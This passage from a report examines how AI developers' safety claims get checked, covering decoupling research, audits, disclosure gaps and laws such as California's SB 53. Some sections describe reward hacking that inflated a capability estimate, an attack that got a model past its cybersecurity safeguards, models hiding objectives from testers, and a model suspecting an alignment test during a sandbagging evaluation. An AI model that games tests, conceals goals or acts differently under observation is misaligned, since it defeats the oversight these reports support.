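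The motives also vary. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, compared 17 multinational corporations, matched by industry and region, that differed in how far they practised social responsibility. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders with a stake in the companies. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some did so unintentionally, as their managers tried to learn what to do in a complex situation with inconsistent demands. A reviewer who finds that a developer skipped a promised test therefore needs more evidence to call it deceit.

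### Policy without practice, and practice without results

Most earlier researchers studied the gap between policy and practice, where an organization adopts a rule and doesn't follow it. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that a second gap, means-ends decoupling, had become more common and did more harm. In this case the organization follows the rule, but the activity has little connection to the goal the rule was meant to serve.

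Bromley and Powell attributed the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which make it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out. Organizations respond by implementing their policies and measuring the activity, even where nobody knows whether it works. Bromley and Powell expected this to make internal structures more complex, keep reform going indefinitely, and shift resources away from the organization's main purpose.

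*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes how formal compliance separated from practice at an international development charity that worked on energy, food, water and poverty in Southeast Asia. Donors wanted proof that the charity managed their money well, so its British head office introduced a count of beneficiaries. Staff in Asia then moved away from small experimental projects suited to local conditions and repeated the projects that produced the largest counts. They avoided advocacy because its beneficiaries are hard to count. Counting toilets replaced the goal of better health. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that people became healthier. The director for Asia told the researchers that "for us it's a failure", although the work looked like a success on paper.

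An auditor could have visited every village, counted the toilets and confirmed the charity's figures. That would have been real verification, since the figures could have turned out to be false, but it would have missed the failure, which someone could find only by measuring health. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate responsibility has to move from studying whether companies carry out their activities to studying how those activities affect the environment and society.

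The same limit applies to AI safety documents. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for dangerous biological knowledge before every major release. A reviewer with access to the company's logs can compare test and release dates, and a missing test would expose a gap between policy and practice. If the developer ran every test on time, the reviewer will report full compliance, even if the test is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's doubts about its own test of DNA-screening evasion, described earlier, show that even a faithfully run test can have this problem.

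Vague policies are a problem even for the simpler check. Under one developer's framework, an advisory group "may opt to get" outside opinion. The company complies whether or not it asks, so a reviewer has almost nothing to find false. This is what Meyer and Rowan meant when they listed vacuous goals among the tools of decoupling.

Measuring results directly is much harder for AI than for village health, because the harms that developers most want to prevent are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that good safeguards halve a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. If 12 companies operated for ten years, the chance that none of them caused one would be

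- with good safeguards: 0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.55
- without them: 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

A decade without a catastrophe would be less than twice as likely with the safeguards as without them, so it would be weak evidence that they worked. Reviewers need results they can observe sooner, such as whether skilled attackers with enough time can get past a safeguard, or whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release. These results are still only substitutes for safety, and a company can come to pursue them instead of safety itself.

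### What people inside organizations report about AI policies

Researchers have found both gaps in organizations that build or use AI, though mostly in work on fairness and ethics. The most detailed account from inside these organizations, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), is now several years old. It draws on about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and on interviews with 25 people. Most of the interviewees were current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus.

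Most of the ethics workers said colleagues welcomed them and agreed with their aims. They still struggled to change products, because they had little authority and the companies organized their work around launches. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay the release. Company targets rewarded revenue and user numbers. An intern at one company said his team needed firm proof that harmful features would cost more money than they made, which he never saw in his time there. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

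One of the four other interviewees, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A manager like him could honestly sign a statement that he knew of no problems, which is why auditors ask whether the people who sign are in a position to know.

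The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns. The people who agreed to talk may differ from those who refused, so the interviews can show how ethics work stalls but not how often. The interviews also took place before AI developers began publishing safety frameworks. A team with formal power to block a release could fare better than the advisers in this study, who had to rely on persuasion.

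*Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviewed the wider research on why responsible AI efforts fall short. It found both kinds of decoupling. Some organizations adopt responsible AI policies without carrying them out, and others carry them out without reaching their goals. Practitioners could advance or hinder implementation. The review shows that the two concepts fit the problems researchers have described, but it doesn't establish how many organizations have each problem.

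The main recent source of numbers is a survey reported in *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) by the AAA-ICDR Institute, part of the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court. The institute surveyed 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organizations with yearly revenue of at least $100 million. Most of these organizations use AI in their operations, and the institute did not single out developers of the most advanced models.

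| What the leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Formal principles or policies for AI governance | 87% |
| Governance that works effectively in practice | 22% |
| Good structures but inconsistent execution | 56% |
| A significant gap between policies and practices | 20% |
| Very confident that they could show regulators, auditors or courts enough evidence of their decisions | 22% |
| A clear process for escalating incidents | 33% |

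All of these figures are self-reports, so they are assertions in the sense used here, but they are still useful evidence about other assertions. An organization with an AI policy can truthfully announce in public that it has one, yet leaders of most such organizations conceded in the survey that the policy works unevenly or hardly at all. Even if everyone who said that governance works came from an organization with a policy, they would make up only about a quarter of that group (22 out of 87). A customer who knows only that a supplier has an AI policy therefore knows very little about whether the supplier follows it.

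Executives' admissions of governance failures deserve more weight than their assurances that governance works. They have little reason to invent failures, except perhaps to win a bigger budget, and only 6% named adequate resources as the factor that most separates effective governance from ineffective. Nobody checked the claims of the 22% who said that their governance works. They may be right, or they may resemble the director who saw no problems. "Works" can also mean either that staff follow the policy or that the policy prevents harm, so the survey can't distinguish between the two kinds of decoupling.

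Companies also reported less governance when the questions were more specific. While 87% had a policy, 72% said they applied governance during development and testing, 37% when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy, and 4% when retiring it. Anyone relying on a company's own answers will probably learn more by asking what happened at a particular step than by asking whether it has a framework.

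### When companies follow through

The best evidence on what narrows the gap comes from air pollution regulation. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to regulate themselves. It tested when these symbolic commitments led to better compliance practices and outcomes, so it bears on both gaps.

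Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Regular inspection makes it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, and inspecting competitors too means that a facility doesn't lose business by keeping its word. Facilities were also more likely to keep commitments they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions. A facility that makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away.

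Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. Self-regulation therefore worked worst at the facilities that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that it can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

These are patterns in existing data, so they leave some doubt about cause. Managers who volunteer without being threatened may already care more about compliance and might have improved anyway. Applying findings from factories to AI developers adds more doubt. An air pollution inspector can measure what leaves a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, while an inspector at an AI developer has no agreed measure of danger and no agreed limit. The finding about surveillance probably applies best to promises with observable steps, such as running a named test before release or reporting an incident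 within a set number of days.

### Whether audits improve organizations or only make them auditable

More inspection may itself cause the second gap. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread rapidly since the 1980s, especially in Britain and North America. Ramoglou and colleagues, who draw on Power's work, link its growth to declining trust in organizations.

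In Power's account, auditors can't watch all the work of a hospital or a university and often lack the expertise to judge it, so they examine the organization's own system of control, such as its procedures, records and sign-offs. Organizations respond by having staff write down their objectives and document their decisions. This makes the organization easier to audit but doesn't necessarily improve how it treats patients or teaches students. When a scandal reveals that audits missed something, people usually demand more of them.

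Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organization may set up a unit to satisfy the auditors and shield everyone else from them, which separates policy from practice. Or the auditors' measures may come to determine how the work is done, as the beneficiary count did at the charity, which separates practice from its goal. Ramoglou and colleagues also cite research on universities where a preoccupation with rankings and metrics distracted staff from teaching and research.

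The Wirecard case only partly supports this argument. EY's reported reliance on screenshots resembles a ritual, but asking the banks directly exposed the missing money, however well the company had prepared its paperwork. Power's objection is stronger against audits of procedures than against tests of a specific fact that the company can't control.

There is also evidence that checks can change conduct. The facilities Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more often under close surveillance. When researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how factories' environmental auditors were chosen and paid, and how their work was rechecked, the factories cut their pollution.

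If outsiders stop auditing, they also have to return to the logic of confidence and assume that everyone is doing their job. Bromley and Powell's account implies that demands for accountability have made it harder to adopt a policy and ignore it. But those demands don't guarantee that the policy is a good one. This is a reason to add tests of results to an audit of procedures, but only a weak reason to abandon auditing.

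Even a good audit can fail if nobody has to act on it. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, for example, requires a bias audit but sets no result that would bar an employer from using the tool. In a survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were never implemented.

### Rules meant as ceremony, and ceremonies that become real

Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers often play an "institutional game," in which they promote a practice but silently expect organizations to adopt it only for show. Policymakers may know that a measure is crude, but saying so would damage their professional standing. They rely on experienced organizations to understand that they should produce the figures and carry on with their real work.

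Formal compliance without practice works only among people who share the same background assumptions. Ramoglou and colleagues compare it to theatre, where actors and audience both know they are at a performance. An organization from another culture may not realize that a measure is only for show, and may damage itself by implementing it in earnest. Ramoglou and colleagues recommend that policymakers explain openly what they expect and why.

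They limit the argument to auditing and accounting practices that turn organizational life into numbers. They exclude practices that express ethical commitments, such as respect for people and the environment, which they think organizations must endorse on moral grounds. AI safety rules include both kinds. A promise not to release a model that could help someone kill thousands of people is an ethical commitment, while a benchmark score used to decide whether a model is that dangerous is the kind of number they distrust. Under their argument, a developer might be excused for taking a bad benchmark lightly, but not for taking the promise lightly.

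If a law requires a developer to publish a safety document but gives nobody the task of checking it, lawmakers may have wanted only the document, or they may have lacked the money for inspectors or the votes for a stronger law. An outsider can seldom tell which. In each case, anyone who relies on legal compliance as evidence of safety can conclude little more from the document than that the company met the requirement.

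An organization can also begin to practise a policy that it first adopted for show, which sociologists call recoupling. A company may create a safety team mainly to impress outsiders, but the people it hires may take the job seriously, and they can cite the company's published promises when they argue with a product manager. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that her company's leaders must have supported the work to some extent, or her team would not have existed.

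Several of these workers did change products. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. Others looked for influential allies within a team, or tried to join projects early enough to shape the design. But their results depended on personal relationships, and a reorganization could undo them. Many interviewees wanted leaders to make early reviews compulsory and to give ethics staff the authority to require changes before launch.

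The pattern in the AAA-ICDR survey looks like recoupling. Among organizations that use AI extensively, 63% had a clear process for escalating incidents, compared with 3% of those that use it little. Organizations may improve their governance as they gain experience, but the survey measured them only once, so it can't rule out that those with good governance were readier to use AI widely. Short and Toffel provide better evidence that symbolic commitments can become real, because they followed facilities over time and found that the outcome depended on who was monitoring them.

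Recoupling can also move an organization from the first gap to the second. The charity's Asian office put its reporting policy fully into practice, and its health work suffered as a result. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it paid bonuses for finishing every required safety test on schedule. Its staff would run the tests but also have a reason to prefer ones that are quick to run and easy to pass.

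## How a company's own claim comes to read as verified

A company's claim about its model can come to read as verified even though nobody has checked it or lied about it. The claim passes from the company's testers to the people who write the system card, then to raters, insurers and customers, and any of them may leave out a detail that seems minor. This can happen in five steps, though a claim may skip some of them.

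### A narrow test supports a broad claim

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help in making known biological threats, which would put them over the company's high-risk threshold. According to the forum post *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its limit. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put o3 just below the threshold, or what scores would have changed its conclusion. Answering questions about laboratory work is also a much narrower skill than guiding a novice through making a weapon.

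The complaint applies to other developers too. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

Even the format of a test can change what it shows. OpenAI also gave o3 a virology test by SecureBio, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, in a version where the model picks one correct answer from several. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. In SecureBio's own results with a harder format, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI's figure was accurate for the version it ran, but a reader who took it as a measure of general virology skill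 would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

A test can also cover only part of what a claim is about. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the tests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biology, and that neither Anthropic nor outsiders tested it for chemical risk. Any conclusion about "chemical and biological weapons" would have rested on the biology tests alone.

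### A process stands in for its result

Companies often describe what they did to make a model safe, and readers may take the description as evidence that the measures worked. In its safety report for Muse Spark, Meta wrote that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before the company added safeguards, and that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, credits Meta with separating what the model can do from the risk of the finished product, but notes that the conclusion depends on the safeguards, so readers need to know how Meta tested them and how well they withstand attack.

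Two outside tests show why the existence of a safeguard is weak evidence that it works. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a single attack method that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A statement that safeguards were in place would have been true of both models.

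Outside raters can make the same mistake. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher marks for having dedicated safety teams, although neither company has published a safety framework. A safety team may well reduce risk, but its existence doesn't show that it has. Giving credit for the team overlooks the possibility of means-ends decoupling, where a company adopts a practice that doesn't achieve its goal.

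### An outside tester appears without details

Naming an independent organization makes a safety document more persuasive, and sometimes the phrase "third-party testing" is enough. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessment without naming the organizations, so readers couldn't tell how thorough the work was or whether the testers were free to discuss it. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of evaluation reports, found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

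SecureBio gave much more detail about its own work on GPT-5.5. It said that it tested two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content turned off. It also reported that the model outscored all the human experts on its tests of biological knowledge. These details let a reader see that the results are good evidence about the knowledge of those two versions, but not about the filters, which SecureBio did not test. If OpenAI had written only that SecureBio evaluated the model before release, many readers would have assumed that SecureBio had found the finished product safe.

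The timing of the tests also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders completed some of their testing only after staff had used the model widely inside the company. A model could therefore be "tested before release" and still have gone through a period of internal use that no outsider had assessed.

### A summary drops the qualification

METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A writer who quoted the 13-hour figure without this qualification would more than double the estimate.

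Other scores hold only under the conditions of the test. When AISI let models use 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, their performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance at that budget, not as the most the model can do. If a summary omits the budget, readers will mistake a lower limit on the danger for an upper limit.

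The qualification may also be published in a different document. Google DeepMind's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model did not reach any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its term for thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company defined those levels and explained its reasoning in a separate report. Samadi thinks the two documents together make a serious case, but the card can easily circulate without the report.

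Some developers give their uncertainty as a reason for a decision. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 system card that it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed a threshold for weapons risk but could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections. That decision is hard to summarize correctly without mentioning the uncertainty.

### Others reuse the summary as fact

A company's unchecked figure can appear even in a competitor's document. Samadi notes that when Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with other companies' models, some of the other models' scores came from their developers. Google disclosed this in a supplement on its methods, but a reader who saw only the comparison might assume that Google had run every test.

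Customers and insurers have good reasons to rely on outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues point out that most organizations lack the expertise to evaluate an advanced model themselves, and that a shared audit would spare each of them from trying. They also cite a proposed underwriting standard under which businesses could get better insurance terms by choosing audited models. This arrangement works only if the insurer knows what the auditor examined.

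Reuse also makes one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose that a hospital is considering a product built on an AI model. It sees a passed test in the system card, a good grade from a rater and an insurer's approval. If the rater and the insurer both relied on the system card, the hospital has one test and not three. With the hypothetical test used earlier, which multiplies the odds of a claim by 4.75, a single pass raises a reader's confidence from 70% to about 92%. A hospital that mistakenly counted three independent passes would calculate the odds as

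(0.70 / 0.30) × 4.75³ ≈ 250

The hospital would be 99.6% confident in the claim. It would put the chance that the claim was false at 1 in 250, when the evidence supports about 1 in 12.

### Fragile assurance

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the inference the company draws from it. A fragile claim may still be true and useful, and they don't accuse companies of fraud. They are concerned that people treat such claims as better supported than they are.

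The public can't check one of the test scores in the Claude Opus 4 system card. The test used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic published no examples. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the questions, but without them outsiders can't rerun the test or tell whether it asks for simple facts or detailed plans.

Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is about the second fault and concerns hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues but conceals from its developers. A model that successfully conceals such a goal during testing gives the same answers as a model without one. Good behavior is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio in the earlier calculation is 1. The result shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the claim, however many tests the model passes.

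This is strictly true only of a model that never reveals its hidden objective. Suppose that a model revealed it in one test out of 1,000, independently each time. It would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a clean record would be 2.7 times as likely from a model with no hidden objective. That is modest but real evidence that the model has none. If the model revealed its objective in only one test out of 100,000, the ratio would be 1.01. Testers don't know the rate, and it might be lower for a more capable model.

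Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose in an evaluation: high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. The model may have behaved well because of that suspicion.

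Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside models. They cite research in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a contest in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals were much better at finding a hidden objective than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the contest doesn't show how much the tools alone helped.

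Both researchers work at Lexsi Labs, a company with an interest in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. They concede that interpretability is too immature to close the gap alone, and that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without making it safer. Based on the probe figures, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive.

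The main reply is that behavioral tests are enough for many narrower claims that companies make. A tester can measure how often a model refuses a defined set of requests, or show that a model has a capability by getting it to use that capability. Seth and Sankarapu agree, and restrict their argument to claims that something hidden is absent. A developer can also try to avoid needing such a claim by arguing that monitoring and other controls would keep the risk low even if the model had a hidden objective. Testers can attack those controls directly. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the claim "our tests show that the model has no hidden goals", but not to distrust behavioral testing in general.

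### When the finding is true but the conclusion is too wide

A reviewer can check a claim properly and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four kinds:

| Error | What the reviewer correctly finds | What a reader wrongly concludes |
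|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The main public model is well controlled | All the company's models are well controlled |
| Configuration drift | The system was safe as tested | The system in use today is safe |
| Safe parts, unsafe whole | The model refuses harmful requests in a single chat | Products built on the model are safe |
| Wrong security boundary | The public service resists intrusion | The model itself is safe from theft |

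Reviewers can easily develop portfolio blindness because developers have many models the public never sees, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the product. Reviewers tend to examine the most visible models, which may also be the ones the company has controlled best.

A company can change a product's configuration without changing the model itself. It might connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Providers have also switched evaluators to weaker models without notice when their servers were overloaded, so even the model's name doesn't guarantee which model someone tested.

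Combining parts can create risks that no part has alone. A person might split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests in separate chats, or an automated agent might chain many harmless steps into a harmful result. Good controls can also keep a product safe even if its model has dangerous abilities. A reviewer who tests only the model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the product's risk.

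The security error may have the worst consequences. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's filters or monitoring, so a careful review of those filters then no longer matters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

They propose reviewing the whole company and stating the assumptions behind each finding. Whole-company reviews are expensive, so narrower ones will remain common. A reviewer can prevent much of the misunderstanding by naming the exact system, version and date in the same sentence as the conclusion.

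### How much companies disclose and promise

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the STREAM checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, to measure how much developers disclosed in three model reports from spring 2025. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts independently assessed most of the chemical and biological tests, and the companies could object to the results before publication.

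At least one report fully met each of 8 of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met each of another 8. No report met the remaining 7. No individual test did as well as the reports combined. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for a single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. None of the companies published an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for verification, because outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have shown the company's claim to be false.

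The researchers caution that three reports may not represent the industry, and they had the impression that reporting was improving. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent analysis, found similar gaps in the reporting of AI tests generally, most of which don't concern safety. It collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second result for comparison. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had reported none.

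The nonprofit SaferAI rated what companies promise in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. It scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere for each criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores don't mean that these companies are unusually careless. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

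These scores measure only the text of the frameworks. Excellent practices don't count unless they are published, and a company that writes detailed promises scores well even if it ignores them. SaferAI mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores also don't measure the quality of the promises, so a company can earn credit for a clearly defined danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything. The ratings also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

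For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which included policies, test results and news reports of harm. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't check individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine did, so a company can improve its record by disclosing more without becoming safer.

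Rankings can differ widely depending on what the raters count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%, because it also counted evidence such as research and model cards. A customer can't learn from either rating whether a company keeps its promises.

### Telling deception from honest mistakes

Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a magazine article about an earlier generation of models, cautions that exaggerated claims aren't necessarily deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. An editor who shortens "we found no sign of this in our tests" to "the model doesn't do this" may simply want a clearer sentence, but a company that wanted to mislead readers could publish the same words.

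OpenAI's choice of the easier virology format seems to have been honest rather than an attempt to hide o3's progress, although readers couldn't see its consequences. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained in that report how it had changed another test.

Internal records would usually be better evidence. If the testers never mentioned a limitation, its absence from the system card is probably an honest omission. If they warned that a result was unreliable and a manager deleted the warning over their objections, deception becomes much more likely. A reviewer would also want to see unpublished test runs and check whether the company told a regulator the same thing it told the public. Promptly correcting an error after someone points it out is some evidence of good faith.

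If careless editing were equally likely to favor the company or hurt it, ten errors would all favor the company only about once in 1,000 times, so such a pattern would be strong evidence of bias. It wouldn't establish intent, though, because staff who believe in their product and face a launch date can produce a biased document without meaning to deceive anyone.

Outsiders rarely get the records that could show whether a company made an unsupported claim by mistake or to deceive. Brundage and colleagues expect reviews at their two lower assurance levels to catch some errors but probably not deliberate deception. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels, which aim to detect deception, not yet feasible. A customer deciding whether to rely on one unsupported claim can ignore the company's motive, since the evidence is inadequate either way. The motive matters more when the customer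 is judging the company's other claims, as it does when a financial auditor finds reason to doubt managers' honesty.

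## What AI laws and pledges accept as proof

In the United States, AI companies must publish their own account of the risks, and a state can sue them later if the account was false. Lawmakers there have mostly not required companies to open the internal records behind a safety claim, or to have an outsider check the claim before a model's release. The European Union (EU) gives its regulators more power to investigate such accounts, but it also lets many companies assess themselves.

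The table compares six sets of rules. Companies signed the White House accord voluntarily and can decline to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The other four are binding.

| Rules | What the company may declare for itself | What someone else must check | Who may demand evidence | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Its framework, risk assessments and compliance | Nothing | The Attorney General, when investigating or suing | $1 million per violation |
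| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Nothing before release | The Attorney General; a new state office oversees developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | That the system meets the rules, for most listed uses | Some biometric systems and many regulated products | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, for misleading an authority |
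| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable models | Its risk assessment and conclusions | Model evaluations, with two exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | Its controls and its standards for them | Whether the controls work | Nobody outside the company | None |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether the law applies to its hiring tool | A yearly bias audit | The city's consumer protection department | $500, then $1,500 for repeat violations |

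### California's duty to publish

California was the first state to enact a law specifically on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

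- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months;
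- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The company can put the transparency report inside its system card, so the law largely makes compulsory what the leading developers already did voluntarily. The law also sets no standard for the report's contents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's approach to using third parties, but the law doesn't require the company to use any. A developer could report that no outsider took part in its tests and still fully meet the disclosure duty, unless it had promised otherwise in its framework.

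Breaking a promise in the framework is itself a violation. This gives published promises legal force they lacked before 2026, but it also encourages companies to use vague wording they can hardly break, such as the "may opt to get" clause quoted earlier.

SB 53 addresses assertions most directly by banning materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models and about how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt only if they were also reasonable at the time, so the exemption would not protect an executive who sincerely believed a careless claim.

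Under SB 53's penalty provision, the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, a large developer can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the money. The statute contradicts Seth and Sankarapu's claim that California dropped civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, with SB 53. They are right that SB 53 left out SB 1047's third-party safety determinations.

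The penalty section applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section, though other consumer laws may apply. Even for large developers, the $1 million penalty is modest, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about 18 hours. However, several false statements could count as several violations, and a public finding that a company lied about safety could cost it much more in lost customers.

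The legislature weakened earlier drafts to address opponents' concerns. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they followed their own safety protocols. The audit requirement would not have started until 2030, to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

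Lawmakers had also considered personal liability. An April 2024 draft of the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. SB 53 has no such certificate, so the public gets a document from a company rather than a dated letter signed by a named manager, as a financial auditor does.

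### What California would need in order to verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'", and SB 53 grew out of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, gives the fullest account of the idea since then. On this account, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can verify their claims. The disclosures should also give lawmakers better evidence for later rules, since acting too early could lock in bad policy and waiting too long could leave people exposed.

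SB 53 does much more to make companies report on safety than to let the state verify what they report. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and it receives the summaries of internal risk. But the law doesn't give the office the right to see the test transcripts behind a summary, question the testers or run its own tests. A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but the law names no official who may routinely ask to read it. The Attorney General can demand records in an investigation, but needs a reason to open one.

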